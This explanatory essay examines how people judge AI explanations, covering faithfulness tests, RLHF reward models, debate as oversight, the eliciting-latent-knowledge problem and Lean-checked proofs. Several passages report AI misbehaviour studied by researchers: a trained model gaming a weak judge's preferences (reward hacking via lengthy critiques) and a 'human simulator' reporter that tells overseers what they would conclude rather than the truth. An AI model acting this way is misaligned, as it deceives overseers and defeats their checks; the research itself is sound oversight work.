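# Whose comprehension counts when judging whether an AI explanation is accurate

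## What judging an AI explanation involves

An AI explanation is an AI system's account, in words or another readable form, of a fact, a plan or its own behaviour. Developers train and check AI systems partly by having people read such explanations and say whether they are accurate and understandable. These people are the judges (research papers also call them annotators, raters, evaluators or labellers). The audience is the people the explanation should inform, who may not be the judges. Judges differ in expertise, reading skill, culture and prior belief, so one can accept an explanation that another rejects.

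Suppose a family doctor photographs a dark mark on a patient's arm through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for skin. An AI system labels the mark a melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin-cancer deaths. It explains that the mark has black dots near its edge and an off-center patch with no visible pattern. This explanation is realistic. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches an image for features on an expert checklist, which includes both of these, and infers a melanoma when it finds at least two.

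The patient finds the reason clear and, after looking at the dots, thinks it is accurate. The family doctor also thinks it is accurate, but doubts that a patient would know what "no visible pattern" means. The dermatologist sees the dots but not the patch, and calls the reason half wrong. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the three readers have not all answered the same question.

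### The questions behind a verdict

The dermatologist was asking whether the explanation is true of the world, which covers both the features and the diagnosis. A pathologist can settle the diagnosis by examining the tissue under a microscope. The features depend more on who is looking. When clinicians explained their diagnoses of the same image to Chanda and colleagues, the features they picked overlapped by only 0.28 on average, where 1 would be full agreement. A true description also doesn't guarantee a right diagnosis. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), two medical AI models scored near the maximum for factuality whether or not they had named the right disease.

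An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the system's own reasoning. Suppose the dots and the patch in the explanation are both there and the mark really is a melanoma, but the system reacted to a ruler beside it in the photograph. Rulers and surgical pen marks appear next to suspicious lesions often enough that a neural network can learn to treat them as a sign of cancer. The explanation would then describe the skin correctly but misstate what the system reacted to, and the doctor would have no warning that the system might miss the next melanoma photographed without a ruler. For this reason, the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns against treating an explanation as proof that a model is clinically reliable.

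None of the three readers could have detected the ruler by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more generally, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They argue that human judgments measure plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation seems.

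Faithfulness therefore calls for tests on the system itself. One common test removes whatever the explanation names as important and checks whether the output changes. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the image regions that a heat map marked as most important to their system, then measured how much the system's score changed. That tests the heat map more directly than it tests the sentence about black dots. Another test, forward simulation, gives people the input and the explanation and asks them to predict what the model will do. It scores their predictions instead of asking for their opinion of the explanation.

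Despite such tests, Sun (2026) still treats reliable evaluation as an open challenge, and part of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* checks whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed dropping the yes-or-no verdict. Since an explanation simplifies and so must lose something, they would ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input.

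Sun counts an explanation's usefulness as a separate quality from its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the system's reasoning. Conversely, real explanations can fail to improve decisions. Chanda and colleagues' explanations raised clinicians' trust but did not significantly improve their diagnostic accuracy over the same AI without explanations. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

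When the patient calls the explanation "clear", they are reporting felt understanding. Tested understanding is what a reader can correctly answer, predict or do afterwards. For example, the patient could be shown photographs of two other marks and asked which one has the features the system named. A reader can feel they understand an explanation but fail such a test, or pass it without feeling that they understand.

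The family doctor who doubted the phrase "no visible pattern" was answering on someone else's behalf. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, requires an explanation to be understandable to its intended recipients, whose needs vary with what they already know and change as they gain experience. It lists "explanation accuracy", which most researchers call faithfulness, as a separate requirement. The two requirements are in tension. In the report's example, a neuroscientist gives a colleague the full technical account of a finding, but gives friends and parents a shorter one that is easier to follow and leaves out things that are true.

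A judge from outside the intended audience can only guess whether that audience will understand an explanation. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) asked three board-certified dermatologists whether its system's reports were clear. That choice makes sense if dermatologists will read the reports, but it provides almost no evidence about whether patients would understand them.

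Many rating forms combine these questions. If a form asks only whether an explanation is "good", one judge will rate its truth and another how easy it is to read, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two each judge rated.

### How verdicts reach the system

Developers use human verdicts in training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human judges would probably prefer. Lambert (2026) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They give it a request, such as explaining the melanoma result to the patient, and have it write two explanations. A judge reads both and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which the developers usually reduce to a choice between A and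 B. They collect these choices from many judges over many requests.

The pooled choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives each explanation a single score, *r*. In the most common version the chance that a judge prefers explanation A to explanation B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices judges made. The language model then writes new explanations, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. No person needs to read these new explanations, because the reward model's predictions replace the judges' decisions.

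Suppose ten judges compare two explanations of the melanoma and seven choose A. The best-fitting score gap for that pair alone is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the three dissenters were careless or were the only patients in the group and could not follow A at all.

Adding the same number to every score in the formula changes none of its predictions, so the formula sets no score above which an explanation counts as accurate. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both explanations describe a patch that is not there, the judge still picks one, and the model still learns from the choice.

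Developers also use verdicts to check a system without training it. They have several people rate each output in a sample, then combine the ratings using an aggregation rule, the simplest of which is majority vote. Even a simple rule requires decisions, such as how to count ties. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check sentences written by an AI and counted every tie as "inaccurate".

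All of this assumes that judges can tell a good explanation from a bad one. When they can't, an oversight scheme (any procedure by which people check or train an AI system) can give them AI help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks one winner. In the melanoma case, one system might argue for cancer and point to the dots at the edge of the mark. The other, arguing for a harmless mole, might reply that the dots cover the whole mark, which a family doctor can check by looking. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues offer some evidence for this but say that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

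The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy, with the expert defending the correct answer only half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. In both cases the person hears only one side, but a deployed model isn't instructed to defend the wrong answer half the time.

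Debate has mostly worked better than consultancy, but its advantage over giving the judge no help is less clear. Kenton (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate worked better than consultancy on every kind of task tested. Compared with letting judges answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and gave mixed results otherwise.

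In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what people believed about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The two groups started ten points apart, so their final scores differ less than their changes do. When the researchers gave AI judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The same scheme can therefore help one judge but have no effect on another, or possibly harm them.

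### When the system knows more than the judge

Irving and colleagues group tasks by what a person can contribute. People can do some tasks themselves, so an AI can learn by imitating them. Other tasks people cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. In a third group, people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one without help, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. Which group a task belongs to depends on the person. A dermatologist could write the melanoma explanation, a family doctor might recognise a good one, and the patient may be able to do neither. As AI systems improve, they produce more explanations that the family doctor cannot judge without help, and eventually some that the dermatologist cannot judge either.

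Jain and colleagues had 475 people, recruited online and not chosen for fact-checking skill, fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, scoring 71.3% to its 60.5%. People may rarely have this advantage in other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covered a wider range and found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

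The correct answers in the Gemini experiment also came from people, a separate group that Jain and colleagues describe as high-quality raters. The 75.1% therefore measures how often one group of judges agreed with another, better-regarded group. The decision to treat the second group's answers as the truth is fairly easy to defend while experts can still check them, but it becomes harder to defend as fewer people can.

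The choice of judge matters more when its verdicts are used to train a model, because the model will learn to exploit that judge's particular errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic for each solution largely prevented this, but only after the researchers capped the length of the criticisms. Without a cap, the critic wrote more and more and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long answers.

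Choosing judges for the melanoma explanation means answering three questions that a rating form leaves out. The first is how much patients, family doctors and dermatologists really differ, and whether the cause is knowledge, reading skill, language or prior beliefs. The second is what the differences mean. A dermatologist who cannot see the patch may have caught an error, or may disagree with other competent observers about what counts as a patch. A patient who cannot follow the text has found a fault that no dermatologist would notice. The third is who should decide, and how much each verdict should count. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on whether judges are there to extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or exercise their own authority.

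## Whether accuracy depends on the reader

Suppose an AI system sums up a trial of a new headache pill in one sentence: "The result is statistically significant." Half of the 20,000 people in the trial took the pill and half took a placebo. Headaches lasted 237 minutes on average with the pill and 240 without it. If the pill did nothing, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, so the sentence is true.

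A statistician and a layperson read only the sentence. Here are some beliefs each might form, assuming the pill does save three minutes on average.

| Belief | Statistician | Layperson | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pill shortens headaches on average | Yes | Yes | True |
| A result like this would be unusual if the pill did nothing | Yes | No | True |
| The benefit may be too small to notice | Yes | No | True |
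| The benefit is large enough to notice | No | Yes | False |
| The chance that the result is a fluke is below 5% | No | Yes | False |

The statistician ends up with three true beliefs and no false ones, and the layperson with one true belief and two false ones. The mistake about flukes is an easy one, which is to read the 5% as the share of passing pills that are useless when it is the share of useless pills that pass. If 1,000 pills go to trial, 100 of them work and the trials detect 80 of those, then 45 of the 900 useless pills will also pass, so 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are flukes.

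On the content view, an explanation is accurate if its sentences are true, so this one is accurate whoever reads it. On the uptake view, an explanation is accurate for a reader if the beliefs that reader forms from it are true. The same sentence is then accurate for the statistician and mostly inaccurate for the layperson.

Counting false beliefs is a crude measure because some matter more than others. The layperson's belief about the size of the benefit may lead to a wasted purchase, while the belief about flukes may have no consequences. A reader who cannot follow the sentence at all forms no false beliefs, so under the uptake view the sentence would be perfectly accurate for that reader. Avoiding this result requires also considering whether the reader learned anything. Only a test of real readers could show which beliefs they form.

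### An argument for the uptake view

The case for the uptake view can run as follows:

1. People give explanations to leave an audience with true beliefs about the thing explained.
2. Which beliefs a reader takes from a sentence depends partly on what the reader already knows.
3. So two reasonable readers can take true beliefs and false beliefs from the same sentence.
4. An explanation is accurate when it does what explanations are for.
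5. So an explanation can be accurate for one reader and inaccurate for another.

The claim about purpose is too narrow as it stands. People also write explanations as records that someone might check later, and nobody ever reads many of them. A supporter of the claim can reply that the explanations that matter for overseeing AI do have readers, such as the patient who has to decide what to do about a mark on their arm.

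Background knowledge affects what a reader comes to believe, but often only slightly. Words have public meanings, so nearly everyone who reads "each pill contains 200 milligrams of ibuprofen" comes away with the same belief. The two views disagree mainly when a term means one thing to specialists and something else to other readers.

The uptake view has to count only reasonable readers, because a careless reader should not be able to make a true text false. Someone who skips the "not" in "this mark is not cancer" will believe that it is cancer. The view can exclude that reader and still include the layperson in the pill example, who read every word and gave "significant" its everyday sense of "large enough to matter". But the argument now depends largely on what "reasonable" means. A reading that is reasonable for a patient would be negligent in a medical statistician, so someone has to specify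 the audience before anyone can judge whether the explanation is accurate.

The argument's biggest flaw is that it treats accuracy as success with a reader. A thermometer can show the right temperature even when no one is there to read it. If accuracy were success with a reader, "true but misleading" would be a contradiction, yet it naturally describes the pill sentence. The description is also useful because it means that the writer should change the wording and leave the facts alone.

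The argument gives a good reason to ask, after settling whether an explanation is true, what a careful member of the intended audience would take it to mean. An explanation can mislead such a reader even when every sentence in it is true. The argument does not establish that truth itself varies with the reader.

Philosophers of explanation have long given the audience a role, though mostly in deciding which truths to state. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and points out that the same words can express different questions depending on context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not someone else, or why an apple and not another fruit. A patient who asks why an AI system called a mark a melanoma probably means "and not a harmless mole", while a dermatologist may mean "and not some other skin cancer". An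 explanation citing a feature that melanoma shares with the other cancer, but not with harmless moles, would answer the patient's question but not the dermatologist's, though it would be equally true for both readers.

Peter Achinstein begins with the act of explaining, in which a speaker tries to make something understandable to an audience. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he distinguishes whether an explanation is correct from whether it is a good one to give a particular audience. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First* (2016). She argues that communication matters to explanation from the start, because an audience's interests help determine which facts explain something to them. A supporter of the content view can accept all of this, because the truth of an answer doesn't depend on the audience even if the audience determines the question.

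Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) is harder to reconcile with the content view. Elgin argues that some statements advance understanding even though they are strictly false. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the model shows a pattern that real gases nearly follow, and the error is negligible for many purposes.

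If a pill shortens headaches by three minutes on average, the statement "It won't make any difference to your headache" is false. It still helps a layperson make a sensible decision, because it corrects the false belief that the benefit would be noticeable. But an official who plans care for a million headaches a year would be misled about 50,000 hours of pain that the pill could prevent. Whether a falsehood is close enough to the truth depends on what the audience will do with it, so a judge needs to know the audience.

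### Translating an AI's model into a reader's terms

In the cases so far, the judges could look up the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI system whose model of the world contains facts that no human observer can see. Its example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates a lot of machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a video of the room and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the actions if the predicted video looks good.

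Some plans will look good even though the diamond has been stolen, because a thief might swap it for a fake or put a screen showing a safe diamond in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast the resulting video only if its internal state reflects the swap or the screen. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

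To define a correct answer, Christiano and colleagues model both the AI and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a fact that could take several values, and arrows run from each node to those that depend on it. Every node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values. Someone who observes a few nodes, such as the video, can then work out probabilities for the others. Real minds and AI systems are messier, but the researchers argue that a training method that fails even in this simple case cannot be trusted in general.

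The two nets may have different nodes. The human's might include one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have no node for the diamond, only one for each point in space, recording what is there. The reporter can still translate between them by searching the points for the diamond and setting the human's node to the matching value.

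Let *z* be the state of the predictor's net, *v* the video and actions that the human sees, and *h* the value of the human's node. Simplified to a single best answer, two reporters could emerge from training:

Direct translator: h = f(z)

Human simulator: h = the value with the highest probability P_human(h | v)

The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into the human's terms. The human simulator reports what the human would conclude from the video. Suppose two situations look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and has been stolen behind a screen in the other. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, when asked whether the diamond is there, the simulator answers "yes" in both situations, while the translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

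Human labels cannot distinguish the two reporters when the humans are right, because both give the same answers, and the simulator matches the labels better when the humans are wrong. Christiano and colleagues considered several solutions. One was to have a person plan a theft and then label the result, since the planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a simulator that reasons very well with human concepts would find the same tricks, and would still miss one that depends on physics no human knows. Another was to penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that the simulator has to contain a whole model of a human. But translating from the predictor may become even more complicated than that as the predictor grows.

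The Alignment Research Center, where the work began, then held a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The winning proposals had survived every counterexample published by that point, but the center later described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal. For example, one type rewarded a reporter for giving different answers in situations that look the same on camera, which a reporter could do by varying its answers at random.

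The human simulator shows why a reader's satisfaction should not be the measure of accuracy, since the simulator gives readers the conclusions they would have reached anyway. The direct translator has to describe the world correctly, which fits the content view. But it also has to answer in terms its reader knows, so the right answer depends partly on the reader.

### When two judges have different concepts

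Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify the function *f*, or even to show that it must exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds somehow to reality, so a correct translation runs from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. For two judges, A and B, that gives:

f_A(z) = r_A(w(z))

f_B(z) = r_B(w(z))

Here *w* maps the predictor's state to the state of the world, and *r* sorts the state of the world into one judge's categories. *w* is the same for every judge, but if A and B sort the world differently, *r* differs between them, and the same state of the world has two correct translations.

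Suppose somebody steals a diamond by replacing its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, an untypical robbery that Christiano and colleagues mention. Judge A, who inherited the diamond, cares about that particular piece of matter, while Judge B, who insures it, cares about having a stone of that size and quality. Both ask whether the diamond is still in the vault. The correct answer is "no" for A and "yes" for B because they mean different things by "the diamond", not because either is mistaken about the world.

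A reporter that gives everyone the same answer must now be wrong for one of them. If its developers pool labels from 70 insurers and 30 heirs, it will probably learn to say "yes", and if the numbers are reversed, "no", even though the diamond and the predictor are the same. If the developers instead told the reporter who is asking, it could be right for both, but anyone reading its answers later would have to know whose concept each one used. Where possible, it is better to ask a question that both judges understand the same way, such as "Has anyone replaced any of the material in this stone?"

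That remedy fails if one judge lacks a concept that the question requires. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that all humans share one Bayes net. They suggest that when people understand different things, each person should label the cases he or she can follow. They use "human Bayes net" for an informal combination whose details they leave open. This works if one judge simply knows more than another, but it doesn't help with the heir and the insurer, who know the same facts.

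In the appendices, Christiano and colleagues deliberately set ambiguous questions aside. They pursue what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions that the human already understands and that would have a clear answer for someone who knew what had happened. They count a training method as a failure only if its answers are unmistakably wrong.

Their examples show how they would treat borderline cases. In one, someone secretly replaces a chair, piece by piece, between 7:05 and 7:06. It may be unclear whether it is still "the same chair", but it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. In the other, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. The reporter need not decide whether the object counts as a strawberry, but it should not claim that the object grew on a strawberry plant. In both cases they set aside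 the disputed category and ask how the object came to look as it does. The heir and the insurer could also agree on an answer to that question.

Their example of miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, is harder. In an AI's model, a virus gave ten guests at a party the flu. Its overseer believes in miasma and asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the AI to answer "yes", because something real caused the pattern of illness that the overseer uses the word for. They would want it to answer "no" if a terrorist had poisoned the guests. They add that miasma is too poor a concept for unambiguous statements, and they would not count an error about it against a training method.

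A virologist, unlike the overseer, would call "yes" false because miasma does not exist. On the content view, the virologist is right and the overseer should hear the same answer as everyone else. But an overseer who hears only "no" may conclude that the illness cannot spread at the next party, which is worse than the original mistake. Answering "yes" improves the overseer's predictions about who will fall ill but strengthens their belief in a false theory. An honest answer to the overseer would take several sentences and some teaching, which narrow elicitation does not require.

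Critics of the proposal also point out that humans may be unable to understand what matters most about a plan. Suppose a plan is dangerous because of a fact about transistors for which people have no concepts. People could understand an explanation only if it left out the cause of the danger. They might even reject the plan because the AI mentioned some unrelated flaw, and so reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

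One reply is that the human chooses the questions, and the AI has only to answer each of them truthfully. A person who asks whether the diamond is still in the room can use the answer "no" without knowing how anyone removed it. This works as long as the harm affects something the person can ask about. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where it does not, in which tiny machines have filled Bob's brain and influence which number he names when someone asks him for a random one. An observer who asks why Bob said "seven" would accept "randomness" as an answer, having no better concept for what happened. Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation gives no way to distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons beyond human understanding, and they hope to guard against such plans by other means. The AI's answers could thus all be accurate in the reader's terms and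 still omit what the reader would most want to know.

### A proof checked without a reader

An extreme case arose in mathematics on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The proof was released without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

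In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release. It relied on four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena.

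Computers did most of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves the intended statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

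None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. On a strict uptake view, the proof was therefore neither accurate nor inaccurate when the communities certified it, because no reader had formed beliefs from its steps. That is very hard to accept. A supporter might answer that 17 million lines of code explain nothing until somebody can follow them, but would then be conceding the main point, that an account can be correct before it explains anything to anyone.

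The remaining test did need readers, because even when a computer has confirmed that a proof establishes a formal statement, people have to decide whether that statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard's Xena post shows how this can go wrong, using two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A competent mathematician who starts the natural numbers at one would mistake it for the true theorem, even though the meaning of the code is completely fixed.

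For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. The statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had shaped it to fit the proof. Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

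Readers can also misjudge how much a check covers. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that a computer has checked its main theorem, much as the layperson believed that a significant result was a large one.

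An informal account of a proof has no such checker. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new results from most to least "digested", starting with one that already had a proof people could read and ending with the Riemann proof. Rubinstein has since begun writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide derives the hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

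The Lean check guarantees that the guide's conclusion is true, but not that the guide describes the proof correctly, because a muddled account can still end in a true theorem. Torres reports such a mismatch for another result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean proof published alongside it, and found that the two did not correspond. The successful check therefore did not verify the written argument.

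People therefore still have to judge the guide, and it matters which people. Rubinstein aims for the style of classical analytic number theory, which studies primes with the tools of calculus. A specialist in that field can judge whether the guide is clear to its intended readers. Judging whether it is faithful to the proof also requires comparing it with the Lean code, which takes different expertise.

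## Feeling that one understands and showing it

When a number theorist reads a chapter of the guide to the Riemann proof and calls it clear, they are reporting felt understanding. To measure tested understanding, someone would have to take the guide away and ask them to state the central inequality or identify which later steps depend on the third assumption. Rating forms mostly collect felt understanding, because a reader can report it in seconds.

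### Ways to test a reader

The simplest test is a comprehension question about the explanation's content. After reading the melanoma explanation, a patient might have to name the two features cited in it, the dots and the patch. But the patient could repeat these words without knowing what they mean.

Forward simulation makes bluffing harder because the reader has to predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the tester changes the input and asks what the system would do then. For example, the tester might ask whether the system would still classify the mark as a melanoma if the dots were gone. The system requires at least two features from its checklist, so the answer is no when only the patch is left. A patient who thinks either feature alone is enough will predict wrongly. A careful patient might reply that the explanation leaves out how many features the system requires.

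*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) allows for that reply. Let *M(x′)* be the model's output on a changed input *x′*, and *h(x′)* the output that a reader of the explanation expects. If the explanation gives the reader no basis for a prediction, *h(x′)* takes the value ⊥. One measure of the explanation is its precision:

precision = (number of inputs where h(x′) = M(x′)) / (number of inputs where h(x′) ≠ ⊥)

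If a patient makes a prediction for 12 of 20 altered photographs and gets nine right, precision is 75%. The other measure, generality, is the variety of inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction. The explanation "I call every dark mark a melanoma" would be very general, but imprecise if the system classifies most moles as harmless.

A reader might also predict well without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has each predictor answer twice, first seeing only the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then seeing the explanation too. A reader who gets 14 of 20 predictions right before seeing the explanations and 15 after has gained one correct answer from them, although 15 out of 20 looks good by itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design, with both people and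 language models as predictors.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People misjudge their understanding even of things they use every day. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

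People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that the effect was 0.49 standard deviations, which is moderate. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other studies have found the same overestimate in children, and in experts as well as novices.

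The wording of the question could explain part of the fall. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to operate it, not how it uses short-range radio waves. Someone who can use a zipper might likewise rate their understanding of it highly, then give a lower rating after learning that the researcher was asking about the mechanism. People also tend to give lower ratings the second time they are asked, whatever happens in between.

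Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, addressed both problems in two of their three experiments. They told participants that "understanding" meant being able to state how each step causes the next, and they included a comparison group that explained nothing. Trying to explain something still lowered people's ratings of their understanding, including for things nobody had tried to explain. For example, people who had struggled to explain how a zipper works reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain seems to reduce confidence generally, and may not show people exactly which things they don't understand.

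These experiments concern knowledge that people believed they already had, whereas a judge has an explanation to read. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that having an explanation could make the illusion worse. People may count whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge, and they may take a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust the source. An experiment can test whether readers of AI explanations make this mistake.

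### When the explanation is partly wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people explanations that were correct to a known degree. The participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, looked at curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Every curve consisted of random wiggles plus one added feature, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The feature took up 15% of the curve, at a random position, and was about as big as the wiggles around it, so it was hard to find by eye. The explanation was a heat map that highlighted the part of the curve that had decided the class.

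The study used no real AI. The researchers set each curve's class when they made it, so they knew which part the heat map should highlight. One group saw heat maps that covered the right part. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways until it overlapped the right part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted. Guessing would get half of those right.

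| Correctness of the heat maps | Participants | Average share of predictions right | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

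The averages hide large differences between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than chance. When the heat maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Even good predictors often could not say what the AI was using. Of those 23 people, 12 named peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have learned a rule that they could not put into words, which is plausible with abstract curves.

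Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. At 100% correctness, 59% agreed that they did. At 55% correctness, 37% (about 18 people) still agreed, although only two people in that group could name the right feature.

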